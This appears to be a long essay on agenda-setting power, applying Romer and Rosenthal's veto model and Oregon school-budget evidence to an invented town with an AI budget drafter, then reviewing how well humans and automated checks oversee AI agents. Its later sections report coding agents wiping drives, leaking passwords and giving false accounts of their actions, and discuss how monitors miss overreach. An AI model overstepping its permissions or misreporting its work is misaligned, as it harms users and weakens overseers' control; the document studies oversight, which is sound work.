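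In the model, voters may be better off if the official can impose some taxes without asking them, a consequence Romer and Rosenthal called "seemingly perverse and paradoxical". A council with a fallback of zero gets a budget of 90 million. If the system could impose 40 million without the council's approval, the fallback would rise to 40 million and the budget would fall to 60 million.

Their example of a bridge shows the same effect. A highway department wants to replace an old bridge and must demolish it first. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will pay for a new one, even though the old bridge's condition doesn't affect the best size for the new one. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department can win approval for a project that every voter considers too expensive.

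Romer and Rosenthal also criticised proposals in Congress to cut spending by reviewing federal programmes from a base of zero every few years. They warned that an agency could gain from such reviews if most members of Congress were unwilling to let its programme disappear. The same warning applies to a town that asks its AI system to plan each year's spending from zero. That may be a sensible way to draft a budget, but refusing the draft should not reduce the town's spending to zero.

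All these results assume a single offer, a drafter who knows exactly what the approver wants, and a disagreement about only the total. The drafter must also want something other than the fallback. A mayor who wanted to spend only 10 million would be happy with a fallback of 20 million, and the council could not raise the budget by refusing the mayor's offer.

### Oregon's school budgets

Oregon provided an unusually good test of the model. A school district there could raise a certain amount in local taxes without a vote but needed voters' approval for more. Romer and Rosenthal describe this fallback amount as depending on what the district had spent in 1916, increased by 6% a year. Fallbacks therefore varied widely between districts for reasons that had little to do with their current schools, and no superintendent could change them. In many districts the local fallback was zero.

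Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that held budget elections in 1971. They estimated how officials' proposals varied with the fallback, after allowing for family income, the cost to a typical taxpayer and the number of pupils per family. They found a threshold at a fallback of about $211 per pupil, which they interpreted as the least a district needed to keep its schools open. Officials in districts with a fallback just below the threshold proposed 14.3% more than those in districts just above it. The average proposal was $957 per pupil, and all 111 districts eventually passed a budget.

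Oregon schools closed nine times between 1976 and 1987 because voters had refused to fund them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform*.

The simple model fits the results above the threshold less well. Officials with higher fallbacks proposed somewhat larger budgets there, whereas the model predicts smaller ones because these officials have less to threaten voters with. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) develops a later version of the model for officials who are unsure who will vote, and this version allows for an effect in either direction. The evidence is therefore much stronger for the effect of a fallback that people cannot live with than for the effect of small differences between tolerable ones.

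Ladha and colleagues also found that people voted as if they were unaware of state aid, which averaged $229 per pupil and came whether or not the local budget passed. If voters had counted this money, nearly every district would have been above the threshold. Officials could benefit from this mistake without lying, because voters who wrongly believed a refusal would close the schools would accept almost as much as voters who were right about it.

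In May 1987 Oregon's voters approved a "safety net" that let a district keep collecting the amount they had last approved if they refused its new budget. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal compared budgets before and after the change and found that the better fallback sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with a worse outcome.

The schools fared worse. The Christian Science Monitor reported that 37 of the state's 304 districts were relying on the safety net by that September. Hillsboro's voters rejected a $2.5 million levy, and the district cut 50 teachers and all its sports, including a state championship football team. Pupils in La Grande walked out of class the day after a similar vote. Critics called the new rule a "safety noose" because it did not allow for rising costs. Two years later, Mathis (1989), in *Oregon Voters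 To Decide Fate of Tax-Base Plan Next Week*, counted 48 districts in the safety net. One, Josephine County, had no physical education, music or art teachers.

The voters' power to refuse was worth more after 1987, and some used it in ways that hurt children, who had no vote. This does not count against the model, which predicts who gets their way, not whether the result is good. But a town that improves its council's fallback should expect more refusals and make sure it can cope with them.

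Drafters also differ in how much they use their advantage. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987), in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, studied 544 New York State school districts, where 142 budgets failed at the first vote. Officials in large districts behaved more like people who want the biggest budget they can get, while proposals in small districts were closer to what the middle voter seemed to want. An AI system instructed to find out what residents want and propose that might act like the small districts. The council would then get its 50 million, but only while those instructions stayed in place.

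### Proposals that never come to a vote

A veto applies only to proposals that somebody makes. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), Bachrach and Baratz argued that researchers who look for power only in open decisions miss an important part of it. They used "nondecision-making" to mean confining decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. Researchers who counted votes in such a community might find that nobody dominated the voting, because the dangerous subjects had never come up.

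Suppose many residents of the invented town want a night bus. The AI system works from last year's list of services, which has no night bus, so its draft never includes one. The council can refuse every budget for ten years without getting a bus, and it may not even notice that one is missing. Bachrach and Baratz were writing mainly about people who keep issues off the agenda on purpose. Here, nobody may have intended to leave out the bus, but the effect on the council is the same.

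Agenda control is also stronger when a draft covers many things at once. The system can put a library closure in the same budget as school roof repairs, and a council that can only say yes or no must accept both or reject both. Garrett and McCubbins, in *When Voters Make Laws*, describe a similar "Hobson's choice" for voters who cannot amend a bond measure and must either approve it or live with overcrowded schools or hospitals.

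Drafters sometimes offer several options instead of a single proposal. This feels more like a real choice, but whether it is one depends on the options. If the fallback is 20 million and the system offers budgets of 80, 85 and 90 million, the council will choose 80, which it would have got anyway, and the two extra options only make 80 look moderate.

Adding a budget of 60 million would be a concession, because the council would take it. A drafter who knows what the council wants and disagrees has no reason to add it. *Some Simple Tests of Rational Voting and Agenda Setting* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, 2014) derives a similar prediction for Oregon in the early 1980s, that officials would offer only one budget even though the rules let districts put two on the same ballot. But a menu of every possible budget would be as good as a right to amend.

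### Drafts written to avoid a refusal

Defenders of the veto can reply that drafters take it into account before they write anything. Bachrach and Baratz call this the "rule of anticipated reactions", a term they took from the political scientist Carl Friedrich. If a president sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass, Congress will pass them all, but this doesn't show that the president has power over Congress. Similarly, a residents' council that has approved every budget for ten years may have greatly influenced what was in them.

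Research on the American presidency supports this view. Cameron (2000), in *Veto bargaining*, combined game theory with data on vetoes to study how presidents deal with a Congress controlled by the other party. He treats both vetoes and threats to veto as part of the president's power. McCarty (2002), in *Presidential Vetoes in the Early Republic*, notes that scholars generally believe even an unspoken threat of a veto affects policy. Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, review the evidence for 18 of the models' many testable predictions. Some later tests cast doubt on two of the models, but Cameron (2012), in *Vetoes, Bargaining, and Boundary Conditions*, argued that the tests were flawed.

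But the town's figures already include the effect of anticipation. Without the veto, the AI system would propose 90 million. It proposes 80 million because it predicts that the council would refuse anything higher, so the veto lowers the budget by 10 million without being used. The system has no reason to propose less than 80 million, since it predicts that the council will accept that amount.

A human drafter who can't predict a vote accurately might concede extra as a safety margin. In Oregon, 42 of the 111 budgets failed at the first attempt, and the average vote in favour was about 53%. If the superintendents had known exactly what voters would accept, nearly every budget should have passed with barely more than half the vote. An AI system that has studied the council's past votes could leave a much smaller margin, so the council would lose whatever it used to gain from the drafter's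 caution.

Anticipation also works only if the drafter, or whoever gives it instructions, would lose something by a refusal. Bachrach and Baratz wrote that a threat gives power only if the other side regards the threatened outcome as a real loss and believes the threat is serious. An AI system may not care whether the council refuses its draft, but a mayor who wants 90 million and would get only 20 after a refusal would care.

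Some drafters even want a refusal. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) mentions a model by Groseclose and McCarty in which a drafter makes an offer that is sure to fail, to convince the public that the person with the veto has extreme views. A mayor fighting the council could have the AI system write a popular budget with one clause the council cannot accept.

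An approver may say yes every year whether it gets everything it wants or nothing, so the voting record cannot show how much a veto is worth. The override rates that researchers use to study human reviewers have the same weakness. An AI drafter allows a test that nobody could run on a superintendent. The town could ask the system to write the same budget again on the assumption that no approval is necessary, and publish the two drafts side by side. If they are identical, either the veto has no effect or the system would have drafted what the council wants anyway. The comparison would be less useful if the mayor could adjust the second draft, or if the system wrote it to make the council feel influential.

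### Refusing and waiting

An approver can often refuse more than once. Ali and colleagues open their paper with President Obama's message to Congress that he would sign a bill if it came back with his concerns addressed, but "For now, I must veto the bill." In Oregon, a school district could hold several levy elections in the same year. Only 15 of 105 school levies passed in May 1984, according to Education Week's *Grades Are Skewed* (1984). Jan Ryan, a state official, said that residents "tend to vote 'no' the first time" to make the districts trim their budgets.

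The 1971 elections suggest that this did not work very well. Ladha and colleagues looked at what officials did in the 42 districts where the first vote failed:

- 16 put the same budget to the voters again
- 3 asked for slightly more
- 23 asked for less, but only 10 of these cut the budget by more than 2%.

On average, the proposal fell from $985 to $973 per pupil. Even so, 25 of the 42 districts won the second vote, 13 won the third and four won the fourth. Turnout usually rises in later votes, and Ladha and colleagues think people who feared a shutdown became more likely to vote. They cite a study of a Michigan district where voters rejected a budget and then passed an identical one, apparently because more women with school-age children voted. The refusals seem to have changed who voted more than what officials proposed. The official's account and the 1971 figures may both be right, since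 they are 13 years apart and voters refused far more often in 1984.

Holding out works only if the approver can bear the fallback for longer than the drafter can bear the delay. This is difficult against an AI system, which can produce another draft in minutes at almost no cost, while council members have jobs and families and residents need their rubbish collected. The mayor is under time pressure, though, so a delay is more useful if it inconveniences the mayor as much as the residents.

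The drafter must also have a reason to change its offer. Suppose the council wants 50 million, the fallback is 20, and the AI system has both figures. It can propose 80 every time. The council gains nothing by waiting for a better offer, so the system has no reason to make one. Ali and colleagues cite a proof by the political scientist David Primo that repeated bargaining has only one possible outcome when the drafter knows what the approver wants.

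A council can sometimes avoid this by limiting in advance what it may approve. Suppose the town charter forbids it to approve more than 60 million. The system predicts that the council will refuse 61 and proposes 60, which is closer to its target than the fallback of 20. Accurate prediction helps the council here, since a drafter that did not understand the rule might propose 80 and leave the town with 20. But the rule has to be binding. If the council can suspend it by a simple vote in an emergency, an accurate system will predict that a refusal would create the emergency, and will go back to proposing 80.

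The drafter can also commit to a position in advance. The mayor might instruct the AI system to propose 80 million and never change the figure, whatever the council does. Voters might not believe a superintendent who said this, because superintendents sometimes give in, but the council can read the system's instructions and see that it will not. To protect itself, the council would need some control over how the instructions handle refusals. It might, for instance, insist that the system move at least 5 million closer to the council's last stated figure after each refusal.

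### A drafter who has to guess

The best theoretical argument for the veto applies when the drafter does not know what the approver wants. Ali and colleagues study a drafter who can keep making offers as long as the approver refuses them. Their simplest example, in which the approver is one of two types, works as follows with the town's figures.

The fallback is 20 million and the AI system's target is 90 million. The system could get 80 million from a council that wants 50, and the full 90 from one that wants 70, but it has no information on which type it faces. It might therefore start with 90 and come down to 80 after a refusal, because either type would accept 80. But a council that wants 70 can foresee this, so it refuses 90, waits for 80, and saves 10 million because the system can't rule out that the council wants only 50.

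This effect can be very strong when there are many possible types. Ali and colleagues show that if both sides are patient, there can be an equilibrium (a set of strategies that neither side has a reason to change) in which the drafter starts high and then compromises quickly. Unless the approver's wishes are extreme, it then gets almost exactly what it wanted, which makes a veto nearly as good as a right to decide.

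Their main result, however, favours the drafter. They describe a strategy called leapfrogging, which starts with a low offer. In the town, the system would first propose about 50 million. A council that wants 50 accepts at once. A council that wants 70 has no reason to accept, because 50 is 20 million too low and the 90 it expects next is only 20 million too high. A refusal therefore reveals that the council wants 70. The system then proposes 90 and has no reason to lower its offer, since a council that wants 70 will accept 90 sooner or later. The strategy is worthwhile if the system estimates more than a three in four chance that the council wants 70. Otherwise, starting at 50 gives away too much.

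Both kinds of equilibrium can exist under the same rules. Ali and colleagues suggest that the outcome may then depend on norms, meaning what each side has come to expect of the other. If the drafter customarily responds to a refusal with a much smaller budget, the council can rely on that. Without such a custom, a refusal may only show the drafter how far the council can be pushed.

All of this depends on the drafter not knowing what the approver wants. An AI system that has read the council's minutes, its members' speeches and thirty years of votes may know whether the council wants 50 or 70 million. It would then get the full 90 million from a council that wants 70, at the first attempt. The council could discuss its limits in private, out of the system's reach, but then voters could not see what their representatives were doing, and the drafter would miss useful information, such as who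 uses the pool on Monday mornings. It would probably be enough for the council to explain its needs openly and keep secret only the worst budget it would accept.

### How to make a veto worth more

The easiest improvement is usually a better fallback. Many towns would choose last year's budget, as Oregon did in 1987. This protects the council from a shutdown, but it also makes one bad year's budget permanent. If the council accepts 80 million during an emergency, next year's fallback is 80 million. A council that wants 50 million would then approve anything from 20 to 80 million, but a system with a target of 90 million will leave the budget at 80 million. Oregon's older rule avoided this problem by ignoring recent spending, but it left many districts with a badly outdated fallback. The town could instead use an average of several years' budgets, adjusted for inflation, and have somebody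 other than the drafter review the formula every few years.

The council also needs to know what will happen if it refuses the budget. The Oregon voters who overlooked state aid gave up power they already had. If the AI system writes both the budget and the page explaining what would happen without it, it can make a refusal look worse than it is, so an independent accountant should write that page.

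A right to amend removes the problem at its source. If that goes too far for the town, it could let the council put a rival budget to the vote. Romer and Rosenthal thought the drafter's power came from "barriers to entry" that kept other people from easily getting their own alternatives onto the ballot. One barrier was the work of writing a full budget, which a council with its own AI system could now do overnight. The remaining barriers are legal, so a rival budget helps only if the rules require somebody to vote on it. German works councils have a related protection in their conciliation committees.

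Where the council has only a veto, smaller changes to the rules would still help:

- The council votes separately on the main parts of the budget, so that it can refuse the library closure and keep the school roof. This makes some compromises harder, because each side can take the part it likes and refuse the rest.
- Residents can add an item that the next draft must include with a cost, such as the night bus, even if the mayor opposes it.
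- The drafter cannot submit a refused budget again without changing it, as 16 of the Oregon districts did.
- The council has enough time for at least two refusals before the old budget runs out.

None of these rules would protect a council that the mayor could replace, as Philadelphia replaced its residents' organisation. The fallback for a refused budget should therefore cover the council as well as the money. Council members should keep their seats and their accountant until the next election, and they should receive the next draft budget.

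## Whether the approver is able to judge: evidence from people who review automated decisions

A council that can reject the town budget without serious harm to the town still has to recognize a bad budget. If it cannot tell a good draft from a bad one, it will reject drafts at random or not at all, and its veto will do little to improve them. Most of the evidence on how well people judge automated proposals comes from employees and software developers who review them many times a day. Their work differs from a yearly budget vote, but reviewers need much the same things to do either well.

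### What a reviewer needs

In an editorial on humans in automated decision-making, Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025) ask what options reviewers have, what data they see, whether they have enough time, and how far they answer for the result. HUD's 1967 standard of information, time and technical help covered some of the same ground. Studies of reviewers suggest five needs:

- Information. The reviewer can see what the proposal would do and what it rests on.
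- Time. The reviewer can read the proposal and check the doubtful parts before the deadline.
- Competence. The reviewer knows enough about the subject to recognise a mistake.
- Attention. The reviewer is actually looking, even if the last hundred proposals were fine.
- Freedom to refuse. A refusal does not bring the reviewer extra paperwork, a reprimand or blame that an approval would have avoided.

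A serious shortage of expertise, time or information can make the others useless. For example, an accountant with a free week to check a figure cannot do so if nobody will explain where it came from.

Governments have often assumed that reviewers have all five. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, observed that human oversight had become a central part of efforts around the world to regulate governments' algorithms. He argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies can therefore make a faulty algorithm look acceptable.

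### Job centres in Poland

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers into the system, which combined them with details such as age, disability and time out of work. Each item earned between 0 and 8 points, and the total determined the person's profile. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, reports that a third of the unemployed received profile III. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that these people could apply for only a very limited range of help.

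The designers meant the profile as advice and left the final decision to the clerk, but clerks reportedly changed only about 0.6% of the profiles. Yet 44% of job-centre staff told an official evaluation that the system was useless in their everyday work, so they can't all have accepted the profiles because they thought the system was excellent.

The clerks met each person face to face and knew the local labour market, which gave them some of what a reviewer needs. But the authorities kept the scoring rules confidential until a court ruled on them, and other rules made it hard to change a person's category. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* argues that official talk of a progressive, scientific tool "created a smokescreen" that hid a change in people's social rights. A clerk who suspected a mistake was therefore setting a personal impression against a score that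 the government presented as scientific.

According to GISWatch, many clerks saw the computer as the "ultimate decision maker". Others treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted it to suit what the unemployed person expected. The interview questions sounded open, but the clerk chose from fixed answers (22 for the question about the main obstacle to finding work). A clerk could change the profile by picking a more helpful answer, without overriding it, so the official figure of 0.6% may have missed some of the clerks' influence.

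The system ended because of people outside the approval step. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, campaigned against it, and Poland's human rights commissioner took the case to the Constitutional Court. In 2018 the court ruled that the law behind the profiling was unconstitutional, and the government stopped using the system in 2019.

### Staff who caught wrong scores

Reviewers sometimes catch a machine's mistakes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, using a computer-generated risk score as an aid. For a time, a technical fault made the tool show wrong scores for some cases. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared how staff responded to correct and incorrect scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even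 though they needed a supervisor's approval to override some recommendations.

The hotline staff had their own evidence because they heard or read the allegation itself, whereas the tool worked from administrative records. If a caller described serious injuries and the score was low, the staff had a reason to doubt the score. They did not need to know how the tool worked, because they could compare the score with what they already knew. Members of a residents' council could do something similar if they visited the library and the pool before reading what the AI system had written about those places.

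The study does not show that staff caught every error, and faults of this kind may be easier to notice than a consistent bias. But it does rule out the simplest explanation of the Polish figure, that people always give in to a computer. The Allegheny staff were willing to override the tool despite an extra hurdle, because they had independent information and their job was to judge each case.

### Experiments on biased advice

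A consistent bias is harder to catch, because each biased recommendation can look reasonable. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre had about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. A reviewer who sees one loan application at a time cannot tell that the system rejects too many women, though someone with a table of the last thousand decisions might see it at once.

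Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, looked for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too much. In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In one of the experiments, though, they followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a minority group.

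This selective deference did not appear in the last experiment, which the researchers ran with civil servants soon after a national scandal. Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, reviewers' attention depends partly on recent events and may fade over time.

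Explanations do not necessarily help reviewers judge an AI's recommendations. In a field experiment with 228 people screening early-stage innovations, written AI rationales made them more likely to agree with the AI. More agreement is good if the recommendations are right, but reviewers need explanations that make bad recommendations easier to spot. A fluent rationale can make every recommendation more convincing, including the bad ones.

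Most of these studies predate 2025 and concern tools that produced a score or a short recommendation. Newer AI agents propose actions, often hundreds in a single session, and the best recent evidence comes from people who use them to write software.

### Three prompts in a hundred

In its original default mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks the user for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). At some point, 62% of users had either turned approvals off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals off.

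A 97% approval rate could mean that the agent's commands were fine, so Anthropic ran a more direct test. It had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary prompt. The command would not run even if the tester approved it. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

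Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it was announcing that an automated check would replace most of these prompts by default. The testers also had none of their own files at risk, and a developer working on a company's live database might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Even if real users did three times as well, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

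Data from real use support the same conclusion, though less strongly. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and looked for serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. It found such harm in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

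Much more encouragingly, the same company's data show that users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. Plans come up less often than permission prompts and describe in ordinary language what the agent is about to do. Refusing one also causes little delay, because the agent can write another within minutes. Users seem quite capable of refusing a proposal when they can read it easily and the alternative is a better draft. The rejection rate doesn't show whether they refused the right plans, however, and many of the refusals may concern taste.

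Experienced users also supervise differently. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. The share of work steps that users interrupt also rises over that span, from about 5% to 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This may be better supervision for work that can be undone, but it would not suit a town budget, because the council would be stepping in too late if the library had already dismissed its staff.

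### What the prompt leaves out

Even an alert user may not know what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents that misused their access to files or could have done so. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 pointed out a weakness. Some agents wiped entire drives, and others leaked passwords.

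Zhong and colleagues found that user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval (the "YOLO mode" of the title), often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, one prompt asked for permission to run a routine-looking setup script but did not show the code that approval would allow to run.

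People post about failures more often than about uneventful use, so the 290 reports cannot show how common such failures are, but they are more useful for showing what goes wrong. The model was a cause in 168 reports and the software around it in 218, so user review was usually the last of several failed protections. The agents' own accounts were little help afterwards. In 68% of the cases where the reports recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened, and in 11% it gave a false account.

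The town budget could have the same defect. A line that reads "library services, 1.9 million" looks much like last year's, but it may depend on closing one branch in March. The council needs the draft to list which buildings will close, who will lose a service, and which cuts will cost more to reverse than they save.

### Skills that fade with use

Tiredness after 50 prompts goes away with a night's sleep, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents also does lasting damage: "oversight degrades the overseer". People learn to judge work largely by doing it. If an AI system does the work and the human only approves it, the human gets less practice at gathering evidence, comparing options and noticing when something is odd.

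In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an "irony of automation" that the more a system can do by itself, the less prepared its human operator is to take over when it fails. The pilots of Air France Flight 447 are an example. Mitchell and colleagues connect this irony to newer findings, for example that experienced developers who oversee coding agents have come to treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

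Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers commonly train models on human feedback. If tired or deskilled users approve poor work and a developer trains a model on those approvals, that model may learn to produce more poor work.

Much of the evidence for this argument comes from people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, which is not quite the same as reviewing an agent's work. No study has yet followed approvers for years and compared how well they judged at the beginning and the end. A defender of automation could reply that old skills matter less once machines make fewer mistakes than people, just as few drivers can repair an engine.

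That reply is reasonable for tasks with a reliable test of success, but less so for an approver whose job is to disagree with the machine when their interests differ. After fifteen years of AI-drafted budgets, perhaps nobody on the residents' council will have written one. The members could still say they dislike the result, but they might not know that a cheaper heating contract would have saved the library.

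### One override rate, three explanations

An override rate is easy to collect, so organisations tend to cite it. A low one is consistent with at least three situations:

- The proposals are good, and there is little to refuse.
- The drafter anticipates refusals and leaves out whatever the reviewer would reject.
- The reviewer approves almost everything without looking.

A high rate is also ambiguous, because it may come from a careful reviewer, a poor drafter, or a reviewer who distrusts computers and is usually wrong.

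Planted errors can distinguish between some of these. Somebody other than the reviewer writes proposals known to be bad, mixes them with real ones, and counts how many the reviewer rejects. The planted proposals must never take effect.

*Example: three offices*

*In three invented offices, an AI system proposes decisions on benefit claims and a human approves them. Each reviewer refuses 10 of 1,000 real proposals, an override rate of 1%. Each also receives 50 planted errors. For simplicity, no reviewer ever refuses a good proposal.*

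| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real proposals refused, of 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Planted errors caught, of 50 | 45 | 45 | 5 |
| Estimated bad proposals, of 1,000 | 11 | 11 | 100 |
| Bad proposals that get through | 1 | 1 | 90 |
| Bad proposals, of 1,000, if the system expects no review | 11 | 200 | 100 |

The estimate in the third row is the number of refusals divided by the share of planted errors that the reviewer caught. In office C, the reviewer caught 5 of 50, or 10%. If the reviewer caught real errors at the same rate, the 10 refusals were a tenth of about 100 bad proposals, and about 90 took effect. In office A, the reviewer caught 90% of the planted errors, so the same 10 refusals suggest only about 11 bad proposals.

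Offices A and B look identical in every row of the table except the last. The managers fill in that row by repeating the two-draft test suggested for the town's budget and having experts grade what the AI system produces when it expects no review. In office A, nothing changes. In office B, the system writes 200 bad proposals instead of 11, so the reviewer was preventing a great deal of harm while refusing almost nothing. A manager who looked only at the override rate might have abolished all three reviewer posts.

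These estimates are rough because they rest on only 50 planted errors. A reviewer who catches 5 of them might have a true catch rate from about 4% to 21%, so the number of bad proposals in office C could be below 50 or above 200. More planted errors would narrow the range but take up more of the reviewer's time.

The assumption that reviewers refuse only bad proposals is also generous. If Claude Code users catch 13.6% of dangerous commands and refuse 3% of all prompts, 22% of the agent's commands would have to be dangerous for every refusal to be a catch. That is hardly believable, so most of the refusals probably had other reasons, such as a user preferring a different approach. An organisation that wants to estimate errors from refusals therefore needs to check a sample of the refusals too.

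### Testing the council

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends testing reviewers with planted errors. These can be invented failures, outputs already known to be bad, or replays of past near misses. For past cases, experts with plenty of time establish the right answer, and the organisation compares it with what reviewers catch at their normal workload. The difference is an estimate of how much reviewers miss because of their workload.

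A town could test its residents' council with a practice review of an old budget, since it could not hide fifty errors in the real one and a council that votes once a year would produce very few results. Suppose the old budget has ten planted flaws, including a grant counted twice and a pool with no money for repairs. The council finds two in one evening, but eight when it has three weeks and an accountant. It then has a strong argument for more time and its own accountant, and the town has some idea of how much they help.

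The planted errors in the rehearsal test only whether reviewers catch mistakes that have a right answer. They can't test judgments such as whether a library is worth a higher tax. A council might miss every arithmetical error and still know exactly what its constituents think of closing the library. Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Reviewers may learn to recognise the testers' style, or they may become very good at finding double-counted grants but never notice what the draft leaves out, such as a night bus.

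Who runs the test also matters. A mayor who dislikes the council could choose very difficult errors, publish the poor score, and propose abolishing the council as incompetent. Anthropic used its experiment for a comparable purpose, since the results supported making an automated check the default. That may well be right for a coding agent, because the user wants the dangerous command stopped, doesn't much care who stops it, and can switch the prompts back on. But residents' approval is supposed to give them power as well as catch errors, so a low score is a reason to improve the conditions under which they review decisions before anyone considers taking their vote away. To make misuse harder, the council and the mayor could agree on the test in advance and have an outside auditor run it.

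### Fewer and weightier approvals

Several recent proposals would have people review fewer decisions but examine each one more closely. Reid and colleagues suggest capping each reviewer's workload. An organisation would track how many approvals a reviewer gives per hour, how long each one takes, how long decisions wait in the queue, and how many planted errors the reviewer catches. If the load was too high, the organisation would slow the AI agents down, pause the less important ones, or hire more reviewers, rather than expect reviewers to keep up with the agents, as is usual now.

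They would also let automated rules handle low-risk actions that can be undone, and send irreversible or unusual actions to a person. The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) describes a similar trend among developers. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

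These proposals to sort decisions by risk mostly do not address the political question of who does the sorting. Whoever decides which decisions are minor also determines which ones the approver never sees. If the AI system can classify the closure of a small library as a routine adjustment, the council has lost its veto over library closures without any change in the law. The council should therefore set the categories itself and regularly inspect a random sample of the decisions that did not reach it.

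Bengio and colleagues also describe "graduated autonomy", under which an agent that proves reliable needs fewer approvals. If the main sign of reliability is that reviewers rarely refuse, an inattentive reviewer will make the agent look reliable, and people will then review its decisions even less. Planted errors, or an independent audit of past decisions, would give a better basis for reducing approvals.

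Another approach is to let the agent work first and have the user review the result. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that shows the user which files an agent would change and holds back the changes until the user accepts them. It still asks for permission before the agent opens sensitive files, because a leaked password cannot be recalled. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents that could see the effects of their own commands noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the user could still reject the changes because they were on hold.

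On 112 routine tasks, the system needed fewer interruptions without lowering the success rate. The experiment did not show how many real users would reject the three remaining changes. A list of actual effects is much easier to judge than a cryptic command, but a user who receives it after an hour's work may be eager to accept it and finish, just as a council is tempted to approve a finished budget that it reviews the night before a deadline.

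Large, infrequent approvals can also bring back the problem of bundling. Separate votes on the main areas of spending would avoid this. The town might hold eight such votes, spread over two months, with a list of consequences for each.

Some remedies address reviewers' skill. Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating reviewers, training them to recognise their own fatigue, and building pauses into the software. Reid and colleagues would reserve some decisions for humans to make from the start. The town's council could draft one part of the budget itself each year, perhaps parks one year and road repairs the next, before it sees the AI system's version. This would be somewhat less efficient, and the council's draft might be worse, but the members would get practice and have a figure of their own to compare with the system's.

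### An independent adviser

A council that lacks time and expertise can get both from an adviser. Human advisers, like the technicians on Arnstein's partnership rung, are expensive, and one accountant may need weeks to review a budget that an AI system wrote in minutes. An AI adviser, a second system that examines the first one's draft, could work fast enough to keep up with the first.

In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check was a separate model that examined each action the coding agent proposed. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and its performance did not fall as sessions grew longer. On this task, tired human testers added almost nothing to the check, catching only 6 of the commands it missed while 110 got past both.

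The check did less well on real cases. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 actions that went beyond what a user had authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed code changes, as permission to overwrite the project's history. An AI adviser may likewise reliably find a double-counted grant but often misjudge what residents have agreed to give up.

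Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from the case before the check is run, so that the agent's arguments cannot lead to a bad decision. Results were worse when it left them in. The council could likewise give its adviser, human or AI, the figures and the list of consequences first, and the AI system's arguments for them only later. Mitchell and colleagues note that people who see a machine's answer before forming their own view are more likely to agree with it, so council members might also write down their main concerns before they open the draft.

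Independence is harder to achieve with software than with people. Two AI systems from the same company, or trained on similar data, may make the same mistakes and so appear to confirm each other. Reid and colleagues warn that a model used as a judge can share errors with the system it evaluates or agree with it too readily. Using a different supplier reduces this risk but does not remove it. The council should also choose the adviser, write its instructions and prevent the mayor from changing them, because an adviser configured by the mayor would not be an independent check on the mayor's drafts.

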